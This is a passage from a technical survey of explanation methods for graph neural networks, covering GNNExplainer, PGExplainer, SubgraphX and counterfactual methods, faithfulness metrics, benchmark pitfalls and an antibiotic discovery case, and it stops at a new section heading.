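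The two searches give different answers even on the four-node graph. Suppose the network puts C in a class if C's value $h_C$ after two layers is above 2.5, and gives that class the probability $1/(1+e^{-(h_C-2.5)})$.

| Edges present | C's value | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7 | 0.99 |
| C–D | 4 | 0.82 |
| A–B, B–C, A–C | 3 | 0.62 |
| A–C | 2 | 0.38 |
| None | 0 | 0.08 |

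The edge C–D alone is enough for the class, and so is the triangle alone, so neither is necessary. Changing the class requires deleting C–D and any one of the triangle's three edges, which can be done in three equally small ways. If a method returns only one subgraph, its user doesn't see the alternatives.

### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, looked for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

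$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. Because the trained model is fixed, $H(Y)$ is constant, so the best subgraph is the one on which the model is most certain.

As stated, this objective can favour a subgraph on which the model confidently predicts a different class. Suppose the model gives the predicted class a probability of 90% on the whole graph and 1% on some subgraph. The subgraph has the lower entropy, 0.06 compared with 0.33, although it reverses the prediction. To explain why the model chose a particular class, Ying and colleagues therefore minimise the negative logarithm of that class's probability, which is 4.6 for the subgraph and 0.1 for the whole graph.

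A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ subsets of edges, far too many to try. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge $e$ a mask value $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. With the two main penalties, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log P\big(\hat y \mid \text{masked graph}\big) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_e m_e \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_e \big[-m_e\log m_e-(1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)\big]$$

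where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The size penalty, with weight $\lambda_1$, charges for every edge kept. The entropy penalty, with weight $\lambda_2$, is largest at a mask value of 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it discourages half-kept edges. For a node's prediction, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the part of the graph within the node's receptive field.
2. Give each edge a free number, convert it to a mask value with a sigmoid function, and multiply the edge by that value.
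3. Run the trained network on the masked graph without changing the network's weights, and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the free numbers to lower the loss, and repeat. Ying and colleagues did this 100 to 300 times.
5. Drop the edges with low mask values and keep the connected piece that contains the node.

In the four-node example, if every mask value starts at 0.5, C's value is 3.25 and the class has a probability of 0.68. Raising the mask value on C–D lowers the first term of the loss at a rate of 1.28, compared with 0.64 for A–C and 0.16 for each of the other two edges. With a size penalty of 0.3 per edge and no entropy penalty, the first step strengthens C–D and A–C, whose rates exceed the penalty, and weakens the other two. The mask values eventually settle close to 1 for C–D, at about 0.12 for A–C and close to 0 for the others.

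With a size penalty of 0.1, A–C settles at about 0.72 instead. A user who keeps edges above 0.5 would therefore include A–C in one case and leave it out in the other, although the network and the prediction are the same. A moderate entropy penalty would push 0.72 up and 0.12 down, making both results look more definite, but they would still depend on the settings.

Ying and colleagues interpret a mask value as the probability that an edge is present, which implies averaging the loss over many graphs in which each edge is either present or absent. GNNExplainer instead runs the network once on the average graph, which has fractional edges. They justify this with an inequality that requires the loss to be convex. They concede that it isn't for neural networks, but report that the method still tends to find good explanations. The two approaches can give substantially different results. In the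 earlier formula for D's value, a half-strength edge C–D gives 3, whereas averaging the values with and without the edge gives 3.5. It is therefore worth running the network on the final subgraph, because the optimisation may never have evaluated it.

GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. It replaces masked features with values drawn from other nodes, because setting a feature to 0 would not show its importance if it was already 0.

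For their main test, Ying and colleagues attached 80 copies of a small shape, such as a five-node "house" or a six-node ring, to a larger graph. A node's class depended on whether it was in a shape and sometimes on its position there. They checked whether each explanation method ranked the edges of the shape above other edges. The alternatives to GNNExplainer used gradients or the attention weights of a GAT. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than these methods on average, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the hardest dataset.

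To draw the subgraphs, Ying and colleagues set the size to that of the planted shape and kept a single connected piece because they knew the right answers were connected. A user explaining a real prediction doesn't know the right subgraph's size or whether it is connected. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the selected edges may also be scattered when the network classifies whole graphs. They suggest keeping the largest piece where chemistry calls for a connected group, but this discards the other pieces without checking whether they affected the prediction.

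### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to start again for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trained one small network, PGExplainer, to produce masks for many inputs. For each edge, it takes the GNN's final states for the two end nodes and outputs a score $\omega$. If the GNN classifies nodes, PGExplainer also receives the state of the node whose prediction it is explaining. During training, the edge's mask value is

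$$\hat e=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. If $\omega=2$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the mask value is 0.73 at a temperature of 2 and almost exactly 1 at 0.1. At very low temperatures the mask value is nearly always 0 or 1, and this edge would be present 88% of the time. Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature only from 5 to 2, because training becomes difficult with nearly discrete edges. PGExplainer therefore also learns mostly from fractional graphs.

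PGExplainer picks out the edges in a graph that resemble those that mattered across the training examples. This saves time, but it can distinguish edges only by differences that remain in the GNN's final node states. In the four-node example, A, B and D all end with the value 5, and C ends with 7. PGExplainer must therefore give the edges A–C, B–C and C–D the same score, although C–D matters most for C's value. Giving PGExplainer C's state as well doesn't help, since that state is the same for all three edges. States in GNNs used in practice have many more entries, so exact ties are less common.

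PGExplainer also assumes that each edge appears in the explanation independently of the others. Suppose either of two groups of three edges is enough for a prediction. An explanation should contain one whole group, but if each edge had a probability of one half, a random draw would include all of a given group only one time in eight.

Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on graphs with planted shapes and on molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. They scored the explanations by AUC, the probability that a random edge from the expected explanation ranks above a random edge outside it. PGExplainer's AUC was up to 13.0% higher than the best alternative's for node classification and up to 24.7% higher for graph classification. It was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting PGExplainer's training time.

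The result for molecules depends on what counts as a correct explanation. Ying and colleagues considered GNNExplainer successful when it highlighted a carbon ring together with NH₂ and NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues pointed out that rings are common in both classes of the same 4,337 molecules, so they counted only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as correct. Both judgements rest on chemistry and the data, not on evidence about what the trained network used. If the network does respond to rings, a faithful explanation should include them.

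### SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches directly among connected subgraphs and so never returns scattered edges. The number of candidates depends heavily on the graph's structure. A chain of 25 nodes has 325 connected subgraphs, but a hub with 24 neighbours has about 16.8 million.

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. It starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time. If the graph falls apart, it keeps the largest piece. It stops when the subgraph is small enough, scores the result and starts again from the top, 20 times in the original experiments. At each step it chooses the removal $a$ with the highest value of

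$$Q(a)+\lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average final score from earlier rounds that included removal $a$, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph left after it, and $C(a)$ is the number of those rounds. The sum runs over all possible removals $b$. The second term favours removals that the search has rarely tried, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly.

The score is a Shapley value that treats the whole subgraph as one player and each nearby node outside it as another. SubgraphX estimates it by drawing random sets of the outside nodes and measuring how much the predicted probability rises when the subgraph is added to them. In the four-node example, adding C and D together raises the probability of C's class by 0.74 if A is absent and by 0.37 if A is present, so their score is 0.55. The score of A and C is 0.36, so with a limit of two nodes, SubgraphX would choose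 C and D.

Yuan and colleagues exclude a node by setting its features to zero but leave it in the graph, because they consider GNNs very sensitive to structural changes. In a GCN, the node still affects the scaling of its neighbours' messages, so the score does not measure the effect of removing the node.

Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on 50 molecules of about 25 atoms each, labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier. They measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the subgraph each method gave as its explanation.

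| Method | Time per molecule | Fall in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 seconds | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 seconds, after 362 seconds of training | 0.18 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 seconds | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, sampling from the whole graph | 865.4 seconds | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, no sampling | More than 10 hours | Not available |

At these speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer when explaining 23 or more molecules. Its advantage in accuracy disappeared in this test, perhaps because the test measured how much the network's output depended on the chosen edges, whereas Luo and colleagues had checked whether PGExplainer found the expected ones. This test's measure also suits SubgraphX, whose score is an average of changes in the output, while the other two methods look for a part that preserves the prediction. In the wider comparison, SubgraphX did best in five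 of six experiments, and PGExplainer was slightly ahead in the sixth.

The search can miss the best subgraph because, to save time, it considers only 12 nodes for removal at each step, usually those with the fewest neighbours. Starting with the most connected nodes instead cut the time per molecule from 107.2 seconds to 21.5, but the fall in prediction also shrank, from 0.66 to 0.61.

Yuan and colleagues required SubgraphX's explanations to be connected subgraphs because disconnected nodes are hard for people to understand, but this requirement can distort the explanations. If a prediction depends on two groups of atoms at opposite ends of a molecule, SubgraphX must either leave out one group or include the atoms between them, even if those atoms don't affect the prediction. The dispute about carbon rings also applies to SubgraphX's successes on molecules, because Yuan and colleagues counted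 finding the rings as correct on a smaller set of 188 molecules that had no known true explanations.

### Counterfactual explanations

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, looked for the fewest edges whose deletion changes a node's predicted class. Such a counterfactual explanation needs no size limit chosen in advance. It also suits a user who wants to know what to change. Lucic and colleagues give the example of a candidate drug that a model predicts will lack some useful property, where a counterfactual might suggest how to modify the molecule. (Their own method only deletes edges and only explains node classification.)

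CF-GNNExplainer also assigns each edge a continuous value, but it rounds the values to 0 or 1 before testing a deletion. Every change it reports is therefore a change to a graph with whole edges. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{1}\big[f(v)=f(\bar v)\big]\;\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}\;+\;\beta\,d$$

where $v$ is the node in the original graph, $\bar v$ is the same node after the deletions, $f$ gives the predicted class, and $d$ is the number of deleted edges. $\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative logarithm of the original class's probability. The minus sign means that minimising the whole expression makes the original class less likely. Once the class changes, the bracket becomes 0 and only the charge for deleted edges remains. The method records the smallest successful deletion over 500 steps, and the work grows with the square of the number of nodes in the receptive field.

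Lucic and colleagues used three of the planted-shape datasets from the GNNExplainer study: rings attached to a tree, grids attached to a tree, and houses attached to a random graph with hubs.

| Result | Rings | Grids | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer found no change of class | 21% of nodes | 7% | 39% |
| Average number of edges it deleted | 2.09 | 1.47 | 2.39 |
| Explanations with deletions only inside the shape | 94% | 96% | 96% |
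| Average number deleted by random search | 4.70 | 9.06 | 503.31 |
| Class unchanged after deleting GNNExplainer's subgraph | 55% | 35% | 82% |

Random search found a class change for every node, so the failures in the first row occurred because of the method, not because no answer exists. But the random explanations were usually too large to be useful. For the houses, deleting all edges attached to the node changed the class for 79% of nodes, compared with 61% for CF-GNNExplainer, but took 10.56 deletions on average.

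The last row shows a re-test of GNNExplainer with subgraphs as large as the planted shape. Lucic and colleagues are not surprised by its weak results, because GNNExplainer was not designed for this task. A subgraph that is enough for a prediction need not be necessary for it. For example, deleting C–D from the four-node graph leaves C in the same class. The result means that users shouldn't read GNNExplainer's output as a list of what to change.

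A small change that reverses a prediction could also be an adversarial example, an input made to fool a model. Lucic and colleagues distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by their purpose. They cite the high share of deletions that fall inside the planted shapes as evidence that their explanations are informative, but this check is impossible for a real network whose true explanation is unknown. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes two other counterfactual methods: RCExplainer, which it presents as more robust to noise in the input, and MEG, which explains predictions about molecules.

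### Different models, settings and random seeds

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested how stable GNNExplainer's output is on a simple problem. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN models to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges join nodes at random. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours, which produces a few hubs. All the models classified every graph correctly.

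The study used GNNExplainer's scores for node features, not its subgraphs, because neither kind of graph has a characteristic subgraph to find. Each node had four features:

- its number of neighbours;
- the average number of neighbours that its neighbours have;
- its clustering coefficient, which measures how many of its neighbours are also neighbours of one another;
- its core number, which is higher for nodes in densely connected parts of the graph.

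The two kinds of graph differ mainly in how the number of neighbours varies, so Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected the number of neighbours to matter most. In most GCN and GAT models, the neighbours' average or the core number scored at least as high. The scores also changed, sometimes drastically, with the model type, number of layers, node state size and random seed. Only the clustering coefficient scored consistently low. The scores varied even more in a second task, which used randomly rewired versions of four real networks, including the Internet and US airports.

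Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that these scores can't support general claims about what distinguishes the graphs. Their comparison with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer itself, because hubs also raise how many neighbours a node's neighbours have on average, and a model could classify the graphs perfectly using that feature.

The effect of the seed is also ambiguous, because changing it meant training a new model, and two equally accurate models may really use different features. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that the variation could come from the models, GNNExplainer or both. Running GNNExplainer several times on one trained model would help separate these causes. Until someone does so, it is safer not to treat an explanation of one trained model as a finding about the task.

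### A search for antibiotics

This kind of explanation has had its clearest practical success in drug discovery. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, published in *Nature*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) looked for new compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, including MRSA, which resists methicillin and related antibiotics. They measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells, then trained groups of GNNs on the results and used them to predict both properties for 12,076,365 compounds.

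This gave them a ranking but no chemical reason for it. So for compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they used Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does, to look for a rationale, their term for the substructure behind the activity prediction. According to MDedge, the search selected atoms and bonds to remove, and the researchers fed the remaining substructures to the model to find which was likely responsible for the activity. This tests whether a substructure is enough for a high prediction, but not whether it is necessary.

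Compounds that share a rationale form a possible structural class, so the researchers could choose among families of molecules instead of relying on a list of individual scores. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones belonged disproportionately to classes derived from rationales. One class worked against MRSA and enterococci resistant to the antibiotic vancomycin. Bacteria did not readily become resistant to it, and it reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA skin or thigh infections.

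The explanations helped the researchers organise the candidates and decide which to test. The GNNs' predictions themselves narrowed down the 12 million compounds, separate models predicted toxicity, and laboratory and animal tests established that the compounds worked. Searching the models' predictions for rationales could not have shown how the compounds kill bacteria, because the models had learned only from measurements of activity and toxicity. Wong told MIT News that there is strong evidence that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, an electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria need to produce energy.

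The enrichment is better evidence than agreement with textbook chemistry because it comes from new experiments. It shows that the rationales were useful for choosing compounds, but not that each one identifies what the model used. Molecules that share a substructure tend to be similar in other ways, so a class could contain many active compounds even if another part of the molecule caused the activity.

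Wong went further in the interview with MDedge, saying that the method can find the substructure that is "causative instead of just correlated with high antibiotic activity". Pruning a molecule can show that a substructure causes the model to predict high activity, but chemists would need to compare real molecules with and without the substructure to show that it causes the activity itself. Wong also hopes to use the substructures as starting points for designing entirely new antibiotics. This would test the explanations harder, since the substructures would have to work in molecules unlike those in which the search found them.

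## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

To check whether an explanation identifies what the model used, researchers usually remove part of the graph, run the network again and measure how the output changes.

### Deletion and sufficiency

Deletion fidelity, often written Fid+, is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the explanation subgraph. Sufficiency fidelity, or Fid−, is the fall after removing everything else. If $f(G)$ is the probability of the predicted class on the graph $G$, and $S$ is the explanation, then

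$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}=f(G)-f(G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}=f(G)-f(S)$$

A good explanation should have a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. For C's class in the four-node graph, removing edges but leaving the nodes in place gives these scores:

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| C–D | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| The triangle | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| A–C and C–D | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| All four edges | 0.91 | 0.00 |

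The single edge C–D scores better than the triangle on both tests. Its deletion fidelity (Fid+) is still low because the triangle alone is enough for the model to predict the class. A low Fid+ can therefore result from redundant evidence in the graph rather than a wrong explanation. The survey by Yuan and colleagues also describes a cruder version of these tests that counts only changes of class. Under that version, C–D and the triangle each get the worst possible deletion score and the best possible sufficiency score.

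*Zorro* (2021) points out that the whole graph gets the best score for deletion fidelity, although it explains nothing. Researchers therefore try to compare explanations of similar size. Gui and colleagues do this by matching sparsity, the share of the graph that an explanation leaves out. If an explainer returns scores instead of a subgraph, researchers also have to choose a cut-off. Longa and colleagues avoid choosing a single cut-off by averaging over about 100 of them.

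Papers use the names inconsistently. Longa and colleagues and the benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) call the deletion test "comprehensiveness", while others call it "necessity". In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Fidelity+ means adding the top-ranked parts to an empty graph and Fidelity− means removing them from the full one. The signs are therefore roughly swapped, and a fast change is good in both. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, also equate fidelity+ with sufficiency. It helps to check the formulas before comparing numbers from two papers.

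### Benchmarks with planted answers

One can also check whether an explainer finds an answer known in advance, without removing anything. Graphs seem well suited to this because researchers can generate them with a chosen shape inside and base the label on that shape. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* that evaluations of attribution for images and text are largely qualitative because true attributions are expensive to obtain.

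The planted shape determines the label, but a GNN may use something else to predict it. BA-2Motifs, a popular benchmark, attaches either a five-node house or a five-node ring to a random graph. The house has six edges and the ring has five. If the random graphs all have the same number of edges, a GNN can classify every graph correctly by counting edges, and a faithful explanation would then involve the whole graph. Comparing explanations with the planted shape therefore tests what Longa and colleagues call plausibility.

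Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) criticised such benchmarks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three of their objections. The first concerns bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its sums. If one class contains motif A and the other contains motif B, a network can detect only B and use a constant to favour the first class whenever B is missing. No explainer can then find A from the network, because the network doesn't use it.

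Another objection is that a trivial method may find the planted answer. If the shape always surrounds the target node, listing that node's nearest neighbours will score well without using the trained GNN. *GraphFramEx*, a framework for comparing explainers, found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks. PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the target node would visit them, so its ranking depends only on the graph and not on the GNN.

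Finally, a poorly trained network may never have learned the planted shape, and the explainer may then be wrongly blamed for missing it. Even an accurate network may rely on something else. Proszewska and Siddharth trained GIN models that classified 99.6% of BA-2Motifs graphs correctly. They scored each explanation by dividing the number of nodes it shared with the planted shape by the number of nodes in either. The best of three explainers scored 0.50, and GNNExplainer scored 0.25. These scores could be low because the explainers failed or because the networks used something other than the shape.

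Even a network that responds to the shape may need only part of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) re-examined the benchmark in which Ying and colleagues had planted house-shaped motifs. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did a square or a triangle, with similarly low entropy. An explainer that returned only the triangle would score lower, even though its answer is smaller and about as good. The paper proposes searching for the smallest motif that suffices for each GNN and treating that as the correct answer. This is fairer, but it makes the benchmark depend on a sufficiency test.

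A better-designed task leaves a network fewer shortcuts. One example, from the three benchmarks by Faber and colleagues, simulates an infection. In the version Longa and colleagues used, 50 of 1,000 people are infected, and each person's label depends on whether the shortest directed path from an infected person is zero steps long, one or two steps, or more than two. To recognise that an infected person is two steps away, the network has to receive that person's state along some path. There may be several such paths, so Longa and colleagues compare an explanation with each and keep the best score. The last label is harder to explain because it means that no infected person is within two steps. The expected explanation is every path of up to two steps that leads to the person, since the network must check them all.

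*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a graph generator meant to avoid these pitfalls, and found that leading explainers failed when the correct explanation was large. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) used real molecules instead of artificial graphs, with labels that follow from known substructures, and also reported limitations of existing explainers. Real molecules make the test more relevant to chemistry, but the original doubt remains because a network can still predict the labels from something correlated with the substructures.

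### Graphs unlike the training data

Fidelity needs no planted answer, but it relies on the network's output for a graph with a piece missing. Every BA-2Motifs graph contains a house or a ring, so deleting the house leaves a graph with neither, which the network was not trained to handle. The predicted probability may fall because the network was using the house as evidence or because the altered graph is unlike the training data. In *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020), Faber and colleagues warned that removing even one node or edge can produce a graph unlike all the training examples. For instance, removing an atom from a ring in a molecule may leave a chemically impossible structure.

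One fix is to retrain the network after removing edges, so that the reduced graphs are no longer unfamiliar to it. *GInX-Eval* (2023) removes the edges that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the network on the reduced graphs and measures how well it still performs. To check the measure itself, the study includes three artificial explainers: one scores edges at random, one returns the planted answer, and one inverts the planted answer so that edges outside the shape score highest. A sound measure should rank the planted answer highest and its inverse lowest.

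However, retraining makes the test measure a property of the data: whether the removed edges held information that the rest of the graph lacks. Suppose C–D and the triangle each predict the label in every graph, and the original network used only C–D. After C–D is removed, a retrained network could learn to use the triangle, and its accuracy would not fall. The test would then give a poor score to an explanation that described the original network correctly.

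Another way to fix this is to keep the original network but remove less of the graph at a time. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) repeatedly deletes random parts of the explanation and averages the resulting drops in the output. For example, the explanation might consist of the edges A–C and C–D, each deleted with probability one half. The probability of C's class drops by 0.07 if only A–C is deleted, 0.37 if only C–D is deleted, 0.81 if both are deleted and 0 if neither is, so the average drop is 0.31. Most of the reduced graphs are closer to the original than the graph with both edges deleted.

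To test this, the study started with the planted shapes as explanations and damaged them step by step. A good measure should give worse scores to more damaged explanations. With a GCN on BA-2Motifs, plain deletion fidelity rose at first and was highest when half of the shape's edges were missing from the explanation. The randomised version fell steadily, and results on three other datasets were similar. This is good evidence that the plain measure is erratic, but weaker evidence that the new one measures faithfulness, because the test again treats the planted shape as the correct explanation, and the network may not use that shape.

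A compromise, used by a later measure called F-Fidelity, is to fine-tune the network by training it a little further on incomplete graphs. This takes less computation than training from scratch, but the network being tested is no longer exactly the one that made the prediction. *BAGEL* changes neither the network nor the edges. It randomises the features outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays nearly the same. Because the edges stay in place, the test gives little evidence about whether they mattered.

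Most researchers have not adopted these fixes. In Proszewska and Siddharth's overview of earlier work, 16 papers used a measure of sufficiency, and 14 of them did not account for unfamiliar graphs. In July 2026, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* still compared explainers by the unmodified Fid+ and Fid−, at matched sparsity.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

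"Removing an edge" can mean deleting it from the graph or silencing it, and Di Mauro and colleagues studied how much the choice matters. Deleting the edge makes the network recompute everything that depends on the connections, such as a GCN's scaling or a GAT's attention. Silencing it sets its message to zero and leaves the rest of the computation as it was.

Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 3 and 3 from three neighbours and receives 4. Deleting the edges from the second and third neighbours gives the first a weight of 1, so the node receives 6. Silencing those edges instead keeps the first neighbour's weight at 1/3, so the node receives 2. A tester could therefore conclude that the second and third neighbours had lowered the value if the edges were deleted, or raised it if they were silenced.

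A GCN shows a similar but smaller effect. In the four-node graph, A contributes 0.29 to C's value after one GCN layer. Silencing C–D leaves that contribution unchanged, but deleting C–D raises it to 0.33, because C then has fewer neighbours, which changes the scaling.

Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two removals always give the same result under three conditions:

- Adding a message of zero doesn't change the pooled value. A sum meets this condition, but a mean doesn't, because the zero still counts in the number it divides by.
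- The weight of each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist.
- The final prediction depends only on the nodes' final states.

GIN meets all three conditions, but GCN and GAT violate the second. Meeting the conditions guarantees agreement, though agreement can still occur by coincidence in a network that violates them.

The choice arises twice, because many explainers also remove or fade edges while they compute their scores. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore built two versions of integrated gradients. One version puts each edge's gate before the scaling or attention, which imitates deletion, and the other puts it on the finished message, which imitates silencing. They then tested both rankings with both kinds of removal. For each test, they removed the top-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges, counting the two directions of an edge separately, and computed the area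 under the curve of the fall in the output:

$$F=\int_0^{0.5}\big[\,z(G)-z(G\text{ without its top fraction }q)\,\big]\,dq$$

Here $z$ is the score of the predicted class before the network converts it to a probability. By this test, a larger area means that the ranking put more influential edges first.

The study tested GIN, GCN and GATv2 (a revised form of GAT) on nine graph classification datasets, four synthetic and five real. For each combination of dataset and design, the researchers trained 40 networks, ten at each depth from two to five layers. GIN served as a control, and its two results differed by less than 0.00001 on every dataset. After excluding a toxicity dataset on which the networks had learned almost nothing, the researchers had eleven combinations with GCN or GATv2 that were fit to report.

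In 10 of the 11, the result of comparing the two rankings depended on the kind of removal used to test them. In nine, each ranking did better on the test that matched how it was built. The table shows five of the 11. A positive number means the matching ranking had the larger area.

| Dataset and network | Advantage when testing by deletion | Advantage when testing by silencing |
|---|---|---|
| BACE, GCN | 0.48 | 0.35 |
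| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Distance between two houses, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

On the distance task, the ranking built by silencing did better on both tests, but by a much larger margin when the test also used silencing. Only BA-2Motifs showed no clear dependence on the test method, but treating the two directions of an edge as a single unit produced one, as did measuring the fall in probability instead of the raw score.

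A researcher can make an explainer look better, perhaps without noticing, by testing it with the same kind of removal it uses internally. For example, a common software version of GNNExplainer masks finished messages, while many evaluators delete edges. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept GNNExplainer's rankings fixed and changed only the test, the score changed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. The results were less consistent when they built two versions of GNNExplainer, as each version scored better than the other on its own test in only four of the 11.

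Repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph and the same trained network often gave weakly correlated rankings, and using up to 1,600 optimisation steps in a pilot did not stabilise them. So, at least for edge scores, some of the variation that Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov saw between random seeds could come from GNNExplainer rather than from differences between trained models.

SubgraphX's earlier success also looks less certain, because Yuan and colleagues zeroed node features in their fidelity test, just as SubgraphX does in its search. Di Mauro and colleagues instead deleted edges, and let GNNExplainer choose as many as SubgraphX had selected. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class more often in seven of nine combinations, with no clear difference in the other two. For a GCN on Mutagenicity, the two methods also differed clearly in how far the predicted class's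 probability fell, but not in how far the raw score fell or in the sufficiency results. Di Mauro and colleagues do not treat the comparison as an overall ranking, because SubgraphX selects connected groups of nodes and GNNExplainer scores edges.

Image networks largely avoid this ambiguity. If a 3×3 kernel averages nine pixels, each has a weight of 1/9, and setting one pixel to 0 leaves the other weights at 1/9. This corresponds to silencing. Deletion has no counterpart because the grid can't lose a position. The tester still has to choose a fill colour, and a photo with a blank patch may also be unlike the training data.

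Zeroing a node's features is the closest equivalent on a graph, but it can miss the node's role in connecting other nodes. In the four-node example, C's feature is already 0, so zeroing it leaves D's value at 5. Deleting C cuts D off from the rest of the graph and lowers D's value to 2.

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend deleting an edge to find out what the model would predict if two papers had not cited each other, and silencing it to find out what the information that crossed the edge contributed. Their evidence covers only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecular data, but the averaging example shows that the problem can arise wherever weights depend on the neighbours.

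### Measures that disagree

The kind of removal is one of several choices. Some measures zero the features of the nodes outside the explanation, others delete edges, and others delete a random selection of edges. They may then compare the predicted class, its probability or the probabilities of all classes. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that the common measures all fit one template:

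$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}_{G'}\big[\,d\big(p(G),\,p(G')\big)\big]$$

where $G'$ is a randomly altered graph, $p$ is the network's output and $d$ measures how far two outputs differ. For sufficiency, the alterations spare the explanation, and for necessity, they spare everything else. Azzolin and colleagues proved that, for some networks and graphs, changing only the distribution of $G'$ can move a score across its whole possible range. They warn that a bank could exploit this when certifying its explanations of loan decisions, by choosing a flattering measure and not disclosing the settings.

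Their experiment shows a milder effect. They compared explanations from three GNNs that each pick out a subgraph before predicting. When the alterations could replace the rest of the graph with the rest of another example's graph, the sufficiency scores were 81, 78 and 65. When the alterations only deleted random edges, the scores were 82, 84 and 73, which reversed the order of the first two networks. The gaps between those two are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the proof.

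Azzolin and colleagues also found that deletion fidelity can fail to penalize irrelevant edges in an explanation. If a one-layer network classifies the first node in a chain, only the edge between the first two nodes can affect the prediction. An explanation with only that edge gets the same deletion fidelity as one with the entire chain, because removing either isolates the first node. Random deletion doesn't help, because deleting each edge in the explanation with probability one half removes the relevant edge half the time, however many irrelevant edges the explanation contains.

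They propose deleting a fixed number of edges from every explanation, set in proportion to the average size of the graphs in the dataset. If that number is one, the test always deletes the relevant edge when the explanation contains nothing else, but only one time in ten when it also contains nine irrelevant edges. On explanations from one of the three networks, keeping the top 90% of edges instead of the top 30% raised the randomised measure from 18 to 21 but lowered the new measure from 54 to 34, so the new measure does penalise padding.

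Perfect faithfulness should not be the standard for explanations of an ordinary GNN. Azzolin and colleagues proved that perfectly faithful explanations are uninformative for networks that, like GIN at its best, never merge different inputs. In the four-node example, changing A's feature from 1 to 1.1 raises C's value by 0.3, so an explanation of C's exact value must include A. It must also include everything else whose change would alter the output, so it grows to cover the whole receptive field. A useful explanation has to leave out small effects, and someone must decide which effects are small enough to ignore. This result does not apply to networks that first select a subgraph. For those networks, however, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* reports that most faithfulness measures can fail to detect explanations that have nothing to do with the prediction.

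*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explainers by a combined score for necessity and sufficiency, and by agreement with expected answers, on three datasets, two with planted shapes and one of molecules. The two rankings correlated strongly, and the paper concludes that users can trust the combined score where no correct answer is known. But the rankings would likely agree if the networks had learned the expected patterns, and a user with a new dataset can't assume that their network has done so.

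### Training on the explanations

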